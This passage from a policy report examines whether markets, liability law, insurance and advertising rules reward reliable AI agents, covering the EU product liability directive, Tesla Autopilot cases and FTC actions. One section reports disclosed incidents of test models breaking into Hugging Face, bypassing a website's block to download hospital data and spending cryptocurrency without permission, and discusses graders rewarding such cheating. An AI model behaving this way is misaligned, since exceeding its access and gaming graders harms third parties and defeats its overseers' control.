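Some evidence runs against the thesis. Newer models broke far fewer rules in the Princeton reliability tests, even though the thesis implies that vendors neglect reliability. Buyers in VentureBeat's summer surveys became warier of changes made without human review. Some buyers also want controls enough that vendors advertise them. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) presents Nuro, Gusto and Garner Health as companies that use Claude Code's new auto mode to balance speed with safety. Anthropic picked these customers, so they may not be typical, but it evidently expects safety to attract others. It also left the mode off by default for enterprise customers, who can decide when to stop approving commands.

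Vendors lose money and have to do extra work when their products fail publicly. Replit rebuilt part of its product after one customer's complaint, and Railway changed how deletion works for everyone. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reads Railway's response as an admission of some blame. Both companies' changes also protect customers who never complained and the people those customers serve. Concern for reputation can therefore reduce an externality even when the third parties harmed have no contract with anyone involved.

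But this correction depends on publicity. Lemkin already had a large following among software buyers, and Crane named Railway's chief executive in a public post within ten minutes of the deletion. A small firm that loses its records and complains only to a help desk puts much less pressure on a vendor. The third parties are in an even weaker position, because they may never learn that an agent was involved. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with AI for 21 of the 30 agents.

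### Why a reliable agent can still be unsafe

If the market started paying vendors for reliability, buyers would get agents that do the same thing each time, handle reworded instructions and predict when they are likely to fail. But reliability doesn't ensure what AI researchers call alignment, which means that an agent pursues the aims its developers and users intend. Rabanser and colleagues explicitly leave alignment out of their reliability measures.

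An insurer that rewards its claims agent for low payouts during training could end up with an agent that rejects valid claims whenever the customer seems unlikely to appeal. Such an agent could reject the same claims every time, however customers word them, and predict accurately who will appeal. It would look excellent if the insurer measured success by money saved. If the insurer instead measured whether each decision was correct, the agent would still get a perfect consistency score, because failing the same task every time counts as consistent. Its accuracy score would reveal the problem, but only if someone had worked out which claims were valid.

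Making this agent more reliable would harm more people, because an erratic version would approve some of the valid claims by accident. Consistent misbehaviour is, however, easier to catch in testing. An agent that always misbehaves in a given situation will do so the first time a tester tries that situation, whereas one that misbehaves once in 1,000 runs may pass unnoticed. The tester still has to think of the situation and recognise the behaviour as wrong.

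OpenAI has reported cases of agents pursuing a task by means their developers didn't want. According to DW, the company disclosed in July 2026 that models under test had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. By October it had published 19 cases of misbehaviour, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, an internal model doing a research task downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had first blocked it. The model's written reasoning included repeated doubts about whether this was ethical, but it went ahead. In another, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet it had no permission to use.

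These agents were still being developed or tested, and no customer had bought them, so the cases aren't evidence about what buyers pay for. But the website's owner was entirely a third party. OpenAI didn't learn of most of the incidents until months later, so it couldn't have told the people affected any sooner.

The hospital case also shows how seeking dependable results could make alignment worse. An automated grader, itself an AI model, marked some of the agent's answers correct despite how the agent had obtained them. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argues that training of this kind may have rewarded successful cheating before the Hugging Face break-in, which would make further cheating more likely. His argument rests on an inference about OpenAI's training. OpenAI has since improved its grading and cut models off from the live internet during training and tests. A vendor whose customers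 paid for high, steady success rates would have a strong reason to train for them. If its grader checked only results, the vendor could produce an agent that gets the right answer every time by whatever method works.

An agent that does exactly what its buyer wants may still be unsafe for others. If a customer buys a browser agent to pass for a human on every website it visits, and it does, the agent is reliable and aligned with that customer, but the websites' owners would prefer that it failed.

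## Whether liability would change what vendors are paid for

People who aren't part of an agent's sale can't bargain with its vendor, but if the agent harms them, a court could make the vendor compensate them. That would give vendors a reason to prevent the harm. Liability could also reward reliability that buyers can't see, because a vendor whose agent fails less often would pay less compensation, whatever its rivals advertise.

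### How paying for harm should work

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares the two main liability rules. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, though in product law the injured person usually still has to prove the product was defective. Under negligence, the company pays only if it took less care than the court considers reasonable.

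The agent in the earlier example fails badly on one task in 10,000 and costs third parties $50,000 each time. Suppose its vendor can add several safeguards, each of which costs $1 per task and halves the remaining risk.

| Safeguards | Cost per task | Average harm to third parties per task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 1 | $1 | $2.50 | $3.50 |
| 2 | $2 | $1.25 | $3.25 |
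| 3 | $3 | $0.63 | $3.63 |

A strictly liable vendor pays for both its safeguards and any remaining harm, so it stops at two safeguards because a third would cost $1 and prevent only 63 cents of harm. A negligence rule leads to the same choice if the court requires two safeguards. Complying costs the vendor $2, while stopping at one safeguard costs an average of $3.50, made up of $1 for the safeguard and $2.50 in compensation.

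Strict liability and negligence lead to different amounts of use. Under strict liability, the agent's price has to cover $3.25 per task. Under negligence, it has to cover only $2, and third parties bear the other $1.25. A buyer who values the task at $2.50 will therefore use the agent under negligence, even though the total cost is $3.25. Shavell concludes that negligence can produce too much of a risky activity even when everyone takes proper care.

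Strict liability is also easier for judges to apply. A negligence rule requires a judge to decide how much testing a careful vendor would have done, in an industry that has no standard measure of reliability. Under strict liability, vendors decide for themselves how much testing is worthwhile. But victims who expect full compensation have less reason to be careful, so courts often reduce the payment when the victim was also at fault.

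The effect of liability depends on whether the law makes the vendor or the buyer pay. Suppose two vendors run identical advertisements, but one agent fails once in 10,000 tasks and the other once in 40,000, and each failure requires $50,000 in compensation. If vendors are liable, the one with the better agent pays an average of $3.75 less per task and can undercut its rival, even if no buyer can tell the agents apart. If buyers are liable, they would prefer the better agent but still have to find out which one it is.

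### Vendors that can't pay and harm that nobody traces

A company can't lose more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines the consequences. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million of harm, and $100,000 of extra testing a year would halve that chance. The testing would prevent an average of $250,000 of harm a year. But under strict liability, a startup with $5 million can lose only that much, so the testing would save it an average of $25,000 a year, and the startup won't pay for the testing.

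With these numbers, only vendors with more than $20 million in assets have a financial incentive to do the testing under strict liability. Under negligence, the threshold falls to $10 million, because a vendor that tests properly owes nothing if the disaster happens anyway. Shavell likewise finds that negligence works better than strict liability when companies have limited assets.

Liability also weakens if victims don't know whom to sue. Someone who never learns that an agent handled their case is unlikely to sue its vendor. In the table above, a strictly liable vendor adds the first safeguard only if it expects to pay for at least 40% of the harm it causes, and the second only if it expects to pay for at least 80%. *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) proposes raising damages to make up for harm that goes uncompensated. If one victim in four wins compensation, a court would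 award four times the harm.

A vendor can also use its contract to shift liability to the buyer, by capping what the buyer can recover and requiring the buyer to reimburse it for claims by third parties. This does little damage when the buyer can judge the agent's reliability, because the buyer will demand a lower price for a riskier agent. But a buyer who can't judge reliability takes on an unknown risk, which the vendor no longer gains by reducing.

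### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU is about to apply something close to strict liability to software. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024) treats software as a product even when customers use it through the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules unless they are later changed so substantially that they legally count as new products.

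Several provisions suit AI agents. A vendor remains liable for defects its own updates introduce, so it can't avoid liability by blaming a model it swapped in after the sale. If a faulty component caused the harm, the injured person can claim the full amount from either the maker of the product or the maker of the component, who could be the model's developer. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer is also liable. No contract can limit what any of them owes the injured person.

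A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and courts must consider how the company presented it. A vendor that promises "no human in the loop" could therefore increase its liability, since people would expect such an agent to be safe without supervision. Warnings alone can't make a defective product acceptable. But the test concerns safety, not usefulness, so an agent that fails half its tasks without causing harm isn't defective.

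The directive also lets a court order the vendor to disclose relevant records once a claim looks plausible, with protection for trade secrets. If the vendor refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction or a breach of mandatory safety rules. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. Vendors can rebut all these presumptions.

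These rules make test results more valuable to a vendor, because good ones could help it rebut a presumption. Avoiding tests is a poor defence, because a vendor's own ignorance of a defect doesn't excuse it. The vendor can escape liability if the most advanced knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect.

The biggest limit is that only people can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data. Property used only for work doesn't count, and neither does data used for work even part of the time. This table applies the rules to some hypothetical failures, assuming that a defect in the agent caused each one.

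| What the agent does | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Deletes a family's only copies of its photographs | Yes |
| Loses an urgent referral, so a patient's illness gets worse | Yes |
| Deletes a car rental firm's bookings | No, because a company can't claim |
| Leaves a driver without a car and with a taxi to pay for | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Deletes a freelance designer's client files | No, because the data are for work |
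| Sends a customer's address to a stranger | No, though data protection law may apply |

The directive does not cover most of the failures that vendors of business agents have to worry about, such as wrong refunds, lost records and bad forecasts. PocketOS and its rental firms could not have used it, and neither could SaaStr after Replit's agent deleted its database. They would have to rely on their contracts or on other national law, which the directive leaves in place. Lawmakers excluded work data to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. The directive therefore gives vendors a strong incentive to prevent physical injury and a much weaker one to make an invoice agent dependable.

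National governments also have to write the directive into their own laws by 9 December 2026, and many were behind. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by about August. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no publicly known progress. EU directives generally bind governments rather than companies, so people harmed in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on older law for a time.

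The national laws will differ. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Sweden and Finland dropped the word "excessive" from the test of how difficult a case must be to prove, which could make the presumption easier to obtain. Finland also refuses vendors the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps it for most products. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that the presumptions may in practice reverse the burden of proof for complex products.

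In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive, which could have filled some of the gap for businesses by making fault-based claims easier for any victim to prove, companies included. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, whose maker has to pay for the damage. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. But the AI Act aims to prevent harm and doesn't create a right to compensation.

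Van Sparrentak also wants liability to cover the testing and development of AI. The product directive may not cover harm done then, because a company is not liable if it proves that it had not placed the product on the market or put it into service. The issue has become more pressing since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during tests. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) lists harm before commercial release among the unresolved questions, along with how to divide responsibility among the companies that build and supply an AI system.

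### Court cases and bills in North America

The best-known North American case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, made the buyer of a chatbot pay. A passenger booked flights after a grandmother's death, relying on the airline's chatbot, which had said customers could claim the bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy didn't allow this. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument.

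The decision stands, but it doesn't bind other courts, and few people would bring a case over such a small sum. It also affects vendors only indirectly. An airline that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to look for a more accurate agent, if it can identify one.

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that someone else shares the blame, so the law doesn't make vendors strictly liable for what their agents do.

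A draft federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would protect people who have no contract to rely on. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. But if the fault lies in the permissions that a separate vendor gave the agent, a rule aimed at model developers could miss the company best able to prevent the failure.

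According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. It would leave out almost all the everyday failures of business agents.

### Whether insurers reward reliable agents

Insurance could cover damages that vendors can't pay, especially if the law required vendors to carry it. It could also solve part of the information problem. An insurer that covers many vendors can afford to test their agents and has a reason to, and a vendor with a low failure rate could show buyers its low premium as proof.

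Liability insurance would reward reliability only if premiums depended on the risk. Suppose an insurer covers two agents that cause average losses of $5 and $1.25 per task. If they do equal amounts of work and the insurer charges both the same rate, each vendor pays about $3.13 per task. The vendor of the better agent then gets no reward for its lower failure rate, and the other has no reason to improve.

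Some insurers are refusing to cover AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An exclusion gives a large company a reason to be careful, because it has to pay for any harm itself, but a small vendor with few assets may remain unable to pay.

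A few specialist companies tie insurance coverage to testing. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a San Francisco startup, combines insurance with audits against its own standard for agents, which includes tests for invented answers and unsafe use of tools. Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025 that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, for example, but it would not pay if accuracy had been 85% from the start, even if the chatbot misled many customers.

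These policies show that insurers can make testing a condition of cover, but not that a vendor with half the failure rate pays a lower premium. Jones Day reports that insurers are already factoring the EU directive into premiums and tightening their conditions, but gives no figures. A general increase in premiums wouldn't favour reliable vendors over unreliable ones.

Insurers, too, find this risk hard to price. To be 95% confident that an agent fails badly less than once in 10,000 tasks, an insurer would need about 30,000 test runs without a bad failure. Insurers have few past claims to use instead, and a new model can make those out of date. They also prefer losses that happen independently, as house fires mostly do, but a faulty update to a widely used model could cause losses for thousands of customers on the same day.

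### Tesla's driver-assistance systems

Tesla has sold driver assistance under the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" for years, which makes it the longest test of whether liability restrains claims of autonomy. Both are Level 2 systems on the car industry's scale, meaning they steer and control speed but the driver must supervise them at all times. Conditions for liability are better here than for most AI agents because crashes are hard to hide, the victims often have serious injuries, and Tesla can afford to pay.

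In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the jury awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company and deter others.

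The victims were third parties who had never agreed to Tesla's terms, so the case addresses the externality problem directly. It also concerned advertising, since the plaintiffs' lawyer said that Tesla's misrepresentations of what Autopilot could do had helped cause the crash (Jalopnik, *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*). Tesla blamed the driver alone and argued that references to statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, had misled the jury. It had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Electrek (2026).

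The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least cap punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. The cap would reduce the total from about $243 million to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that supports Tesla, still listed the appeal as pending in August.

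Drivers have also sued. Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died in 2023 when his Model S, with Autopilot engaged, hit a parked fire truck at about 70 mph. His family argued that Tesla's claims had led him to trust the system too much. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* that in May 2025 a judge allowed the fraudulent misrepresentation claims to proceed and called the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading". Tesla settled in September 2026 on confidential terms. A confidential settlement still costs the company money, but other buyers don't learn how much it paid or what the evidence would have shown.

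Buyers who lost only money have had less success. Some Californians say they paid Tesla extra for self-driving software that doesn't work because their cars lack the hardware it needs. In October 2026 an appeals court ruled that they couldn't sue as a group, since they couldn't show that every buyer had seen the claim about the hardware (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). The court didn't decide whether the claim was false. But someone who lost $8,000 has little reason to sue alone if the case would cost more than that, so Tesla could avoid paying most of these buyers even if they are right.

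California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) instead threatened Tesla's licences. It filed its accusations in November 2023, and Tesla later changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) explains that in December 2025 the department found both the earlier name and "Autopilot" misleading. It gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or have its licence to sell cars in the state suspended for 30 days. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirms that Tesla complied by February.

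Tesla went further than the order required. Electrek (2026) reports that in January Tesla stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the US and Canada. It also ended the $8,000 one-time purchase of Full Self-Driving, which now costs $99 a month. By October it had dropped "Self-Driving" branding in Europe under pressure from regulators there, according to a Claims Journal headline.

The timing suggests that the threat to Tesla's licence changed its marketing more than the verdict did. Tesla added "Supervised" before the verdict, and it gave up the name "Autopilot" within the DMV's deadline. The verdict may have added to the pressure, since it came only a few months before the order. Neither the verdict nor the threat to its licence stopped Tesla from charging for autonomy. A driver who wants more than basic assistance now has to subscribe to the more ambitious product, and the fees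 add up to the old purchase price in just under seven years. These changes to names and prices don't show whether the cars became safer.

Liability was slow even in these favourable conditions. More than six years passed between the Key Largo crash and the verdict, and Tesla's appeal could still overturn it. An agent startup with a 30% chance of closing each year would have about a 12% chance of surviving six years. Its founders might reasonably worry more about next month's sales than about a verdict that would probably come after the company had closed.

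### Whether liability would stop useful products

Businesses object that liability punishes companies for trying to make products safer. In *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other trade groups argue that Tesla lost because it offered one new safety technology without adding others. The plaintiffs said the car should have restricted where Autopilot worked, watched the driver with a camera, and braked for hazards outside its lane. The groups reply that these features weren't standard in 2019, and that braking for hazards outside the lane could make a car stop for imaginary ones and cause a crash behind it. A company may leave out a safety feature if adding it invites such claims.

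The point about braking is good, because a safeguard can have drawbacks and a jury sees only the accident it might have prevented. The argument from industry custom is weaker, because if buyers can't see reliability, a whole industry may neglect it, and its custom will then be too low a standard. A US appeals court made a similar point in 1932 in *The T.J. Hooper*, a case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. Most tugs didn't carry the radios that would have warned of the storm, but the court still held the owners responsible.

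Economists answer the worry about innovation by arguing that liability should remove only products that aren't worth having, because the seller of a product that does more good than harm can pay for the harm and still make a profit. This assumes that the seller gets paid for the good it does. Suppose a pharmacy's agent prevents ten harmful prescription errors a year and causes one. If its vendor has to compensate the one victim but earns nothing for protecting the other ten people, it might withdraw a product that makes patients much safer. This is less likely if the pharmacy is already liable for its staff's mistakes, because it would then pay the vendor for preventing them.

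The reply also assumes that damages match the harm. Tesla's total bill in the Benavides case is 5.7 times the compensation. By Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, that would be about right if Tesla paid for only one in 5.7 of the similar injuries it was responsible for, and too much if it paid for a larger share. Nobody has established that share. Damages that are too high could lead a vendor to withdraw a useful agent, or to make it ask for approval so often that users stop reading the requests.

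The other common objection is that large companies can cope with liability better than small ones. At $60 an hour, checking the results of the earlier test for a failure rate below 1% costs around $6,000, so a vendor that repeats the test every month spends about $72,000 a year on each type of task. That is $7,200 per customer for a vendor with ten customers and $7.20 for one with 10,000. Differences between national laws add to the burden. According to Faegre Drinker, business leaders at a March 2026 meeting in Brussels warned that these differences could fragment the EU's market.

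The EU directive lets the maker of a finished product agree not to seek reimbursement from a small software firm that supplied a component. Injured people can still claim from either company. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

Liability can also favour small companies, because they have less to lose. A startup with $5 million risks much less than Tesla does when it releases a dangerous product, so it can skip safeguards and undercut a larger rival that pays for them. Compulsory insurance would remove that advantage, but it would also let insurers decide which startups can sell agents. If insurers can't measure reliability, they might turn away a careful newcomer and cover an established vendor whose agent fails more often.

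## Whether advertising and disclosure rules would change it

People usually can't bring a liability claim until an agent has harmed someone, but a regulator can act against a misleading advertisement before that happens. Governments can punish vendors for false claims, which makes overclaiming less profitable. They can also require vendors to publish accurate information about reliability, which gives buyers a better basis for comparing products than slogans.

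### Evidence before the claim

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Under its policy (FTC, 1984), a company needs a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim before publishing it. The requirement covers what an advertisement implies as well as what it states. A company without evidence breaks the law even if the claim later turns out to be true, although the FTC may then decide not to pursue the case.

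The rule suits AI agents because the regulator doesn't have to test them. To prove that an agent advertised as 99% accurate falls short, the FTC would need hundreds of runs and someone to grade them. Under the rule, it can ask for the vendor's own results instead, and a vendor that never ran a test won't have any.

The amount of evidence a claim needs depends partly on what a false claim would cost buyers, how expensive the evidence is, and what experts consider reasonable. An agent that pays invoices should therefore need more evidence than one that suggests slogans. But the law firm Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standards for AI performance claims are still developing. For example, it is unclear whether one successful run of each task would support a claim that an agent "handles refunds".

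Strict standards can also keep useful claims from buyers. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* gives the example of breakfast cereals, whose makers taught the public about nutrition by competing over health claims. It argues that regulators should weigh the harm from a false claim against the benefit of a true one. The FTC's factors already allow for this, and they would justify more caution about an agent with access to customer records than about a cereal.

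### Air AI

The FTC has come closest to policing claims of autonomy in its case against Air AI. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) read the case as a sign of the agency's interest in AI agents and in tools sold as a way to reduce headcount. Air AI offered a phone agent, sometimes called Odin, as a replacement for sales staff. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) quotes the company's promises that the agent could do "the entire job of a full time agent" and needed "zero management".

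Air AI advertised reliability too, claiming in a marketing video that its AI "never fails to deliver consistent performance". According to the FTC, the agent often couldn't place calls, book appointments or take down an email address, and customers had to write out an answer to every question it might hear. One customer spent months preparing it for a building company, but it read out parts of the script that weren't meant to be spoken, hung up on people and made up answers.

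Most of the case, however, concerned money. Air AI charged $15,000 to $30,000 for a package of software and business coaching, and up to $100,000 for a licence to resell the agent. It told buyers they could earn several times what they paid, and promised refunds if they didn't. The table lists the FTC's four charges.

| Charge | What it covered |
|---|---|
| 1 | False or unsupported claims about earnings |
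| 2 | Refund guarantees that Air AI seldom honoured |
| 3 | Misleading telemarketing, including claims about performance, refunds and earnings |
| 4 | Failure to give licence buyers the required documents, plus false claims about earnings and refunds |

Only the third charge concerned the agent's performance, and it relied on a rule for companies that sell by phone. The FTC could have challenged the same claims under the general ban on deception. False promises about earnings and refunds are probably easier to prove, since a lawyer can compare a promised sum with a bank statement but has no standard measure of how well a sales agent works.

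In March 2026 Air AI agreed to a settlement that includes an $18 million judgment. The FTC suspended most of it because the company and its operators couldn't pay the full amount. They will pay $50,000. According to the complaint, customers had lost roughly $19 million, so the payment is about 26 cents for every $100 lost. The settlement also bans the operators from selling business opportunities and from misrepresenting any product. They may still sell AI agents if they describe them truthfully.

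The refund guarantee shows that a warranty isn't always a sign of quality, because a vendor that doesn't intend to honour one can offer it for free. In August 2024 one of the owners told customers waiting for refunds that the company had run out of cash, but the company kept selling licences.

Customers recognised the problem well before the FTC acted. They had left 78 one-star reviews and three positive ones on Trustpilot, and at least four had sued in 2024. The FTC filed its complaint in August 2025, two and a half years after it says the deception began. A buyer who checked the reviews might have been better protected than one who relied on the regulator.

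The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, has brought a case that was more directly about autonomy. CFO Dive mentions its 2025 action against Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company. Presto had said that its voice system removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders, when people were still helping with most of them. Presto could easily have checked that claim by counting the orders that needed a person.

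### Workado and the risk of giving a number

The FTC's case against Workado shows how the agency treats a numerical claim, although the company's product was a tool for detecting AI-written text rather than an agent. Workado advertised accuracy of more than 98% "across all types of text", according to the Federal Register (2025). Independent testing cited by the FTC found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, little better than chance. The FTC alleged that the company had trained or tuned the underlying model to classify only academic writing.

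A gap of that size is easy to detect. On 200 documents, a tool that is 98% accurate makes about four mistakes, and one that is 53% accurate makes about 94. Most exaggerations about agents would be harder to catch. If a vendor advertises 99% and the truth is 97%, a buyer should expect only four more failures than advertised over 200 runs.

Workado's settlement requires the company to have reliable evidence for future claims about effectiveness, notify customers and report to the FTC for several years. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $53,088, so repeating the false claim would cost the company much more than making it the first time did.

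Vendors could also learn from the case to avoid numbers. If Workado had called its tool "highly accurate", the FTC would have had more trouble proving the claim false. A vendor's lawyer might reasonably delete the percentages from an advertisement and keep the word "autonomous". Buyers would then see fewer false claims but learn no more about reliability.

### What vendors can still say

US advertising law allows puffery, which is praise too vague or exaggerated for buyers to take literally. It also allows some true but selective claims. A vendor can advertise its agent's best test results and omit the others, as long as it doesn't give the impression that the others were equally good. The table applies these principles to invented advertisements.

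| Advertisement | Would the vendor need evidence? |
|---|---|
| "The colleague you've always wanted" | Probably not, because it states nothing measurable |
| "Needs no supervision" | Yes, because a buyer could reasonably take it as a fact |
| "Closes 95% of refund requests" | Yes, but only for the share closed, unless leaving out the errors misleads buyers |
| A video of the agent booking a trip | Yes, if it implies that the agent can do this dependably |
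| A list of features with no error rate | Only for the features |

The video is the most important case, because demonstrations do so much to sell agents. The lawyer Fleischaker (2026) reports in *“Operation AI Comply” 2 Years Later* that the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's self-regulator, has criticised demonstrations that imply performance the AI "cannot consistently deliver". By that reasoning, a genuine recording can mislead if the AI performs inconsistently. The division's decisions aren't legally binding, but regulators and lawyers can cite them. The FTC could use the same reasoning, since it already requires evidence for implied claims.

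### Enforcement in late 2026

The FTC has become more cautious about restricting AI products but continues to pursue false claims about them. The lawyer DiResta (2026) calls this a "dual approach" in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*. In July 2025 the White House told the FTC to review earlier orders that might burden AI innovation. That December the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews.

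The FTC filed thirteen cases about exaggerated AI claims between 2024 and May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026). Seven of the latest eight concerned claims made to other businesses, so companies that buy agents can benefit from enforcement too. In August the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two smaller firms to pay $930,000. They had sold advertising based on an AI that supposedly listened to conversations through people's devices, but the FTC said they were reselling email lists.

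Thirteen cases in that time is roughly five a year. If 1,000 vendors exaggerated, each would have about a 1 in 200 chance of facing a case in a given year. In the earlier example, an overclaimer gains up to 80 per sale by passing for a reliable vendor. Even a penalty that took back the whole gain would cost it only 0.4 per sale on average. Recovering money is also slow if the company doesn't settle. According to DLA Piper, when a complaint alleges only a breach of the general ban, the FTC has to win an administrative order and then sue again in federal court.

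This calculation probably understates the deterrent for large vendors. They have a reputation to protect, and one well-publicised case can warn many others. Competitors can also sue for false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal law, and have reason to watch each other's claims closely. A startup that expects to close within a few years has less to fear from any of this.

The FTC may be starting to give reliability more weight. In July 2026 it proposed a policy under which a wrong answer from an AI wouldn't by itself be a violation, but misrepresenting how likely wrong answers are could count as deceiving customers. DiResta adds that a correction buried in the terms of service wouldn't be enough. Under such a policy, a vendor that advertised an agent for unattended work might have to show how often it fails.

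The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has also warned companies that they remain responsible when something goes wrong with the agents they use, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026). The privacy specialist Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that Ferguson thinks it is too early for new laws but wants companies to keep records of what they told their agents to do. The same article mentions a reported FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR. The investigation concerns agent safety and data handling, so it could affect behaviour that advertising cases don't cover.

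### What buyers do with better information

Even perfectly enforced advertising rules would let vendors say nothing about reliability. Most say nothing, although under the unravelling argument they should disclose it because buyers would assume the worst of silence. A disclosure rule would require them to report it. Whether that would help depends first on what buyers do with the information.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 330 people recruited online. Each person made ten decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan, and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. They could decide alone or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems, and learned afterwards whether the answer was right. A right answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten pence.

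Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. (One passage gives 15% as the lemons' error rate, but this doesn't fit the payoffs.) Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Some groups saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score. A third of the lemons also had a high score, because they did well in tests but poorly in use. The ten systems changed after every decision, so nobody could find a good one and keep using it.

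The researchers expected people working alone to get about 55% of decisions right. The table shows how often people would be right if they handed over every decision.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Choosing at random | Choosing a system with a high score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

With three lemons, the systems were worth using even without any information. With six, they were worth using only if people could see the scores. With nine, a sensible person would decide alone unless they could identify the one good system.

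People without information used AI less when lemons were more common, but they adjusted much too little. They used the systems too little when most were good and too much when most were bad. Their estimates of the number of lemons didn't improve significantly over the 30 decisions.

Showing people the accuracy score helped a lot when lemons weren't too common. They earned 36 more coins for every ten decisions with three lemons and 24 more with six, or about 1.2 and 0.8 extra right answers. With nine lemons they earned 8 more, which could have been due to chance. The score helped people choose better systems when they used AI, but it didn't lead them to use AI more often.

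Another 30 people, in the market with nine lemons, also saw the quality of each system's training data, which identified the good system with certainty. They got about three more answers right in every ten than people with no information. They handed over only about 58% of their decisions, even though the system was right 90% of the time. This cost them an average of 147 coins over the experiment, the equivalent of about five right answers. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust may explain why they didn't hand over more.

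The experiment suggests that simple disclosures can help, because even an incomplete score moved people away from bad products. It also suggests that proof of reliability may not bring a vendor every customer who would benefit. It can't show whether disclosure would lead vendors to build better agents, since the simulated market had no sellers and prices never changed.

The lemons were also unusually bad. Being right 15% of the time on yes-or-no questions is much worse than guessing. A disappointing business agent may succeed 95% of the time, so real lemons could be harder to notice. But a company can use the same agent for months, which gives it a better chance to learn than these participants had.

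### Restaurant grades and hospital report cards

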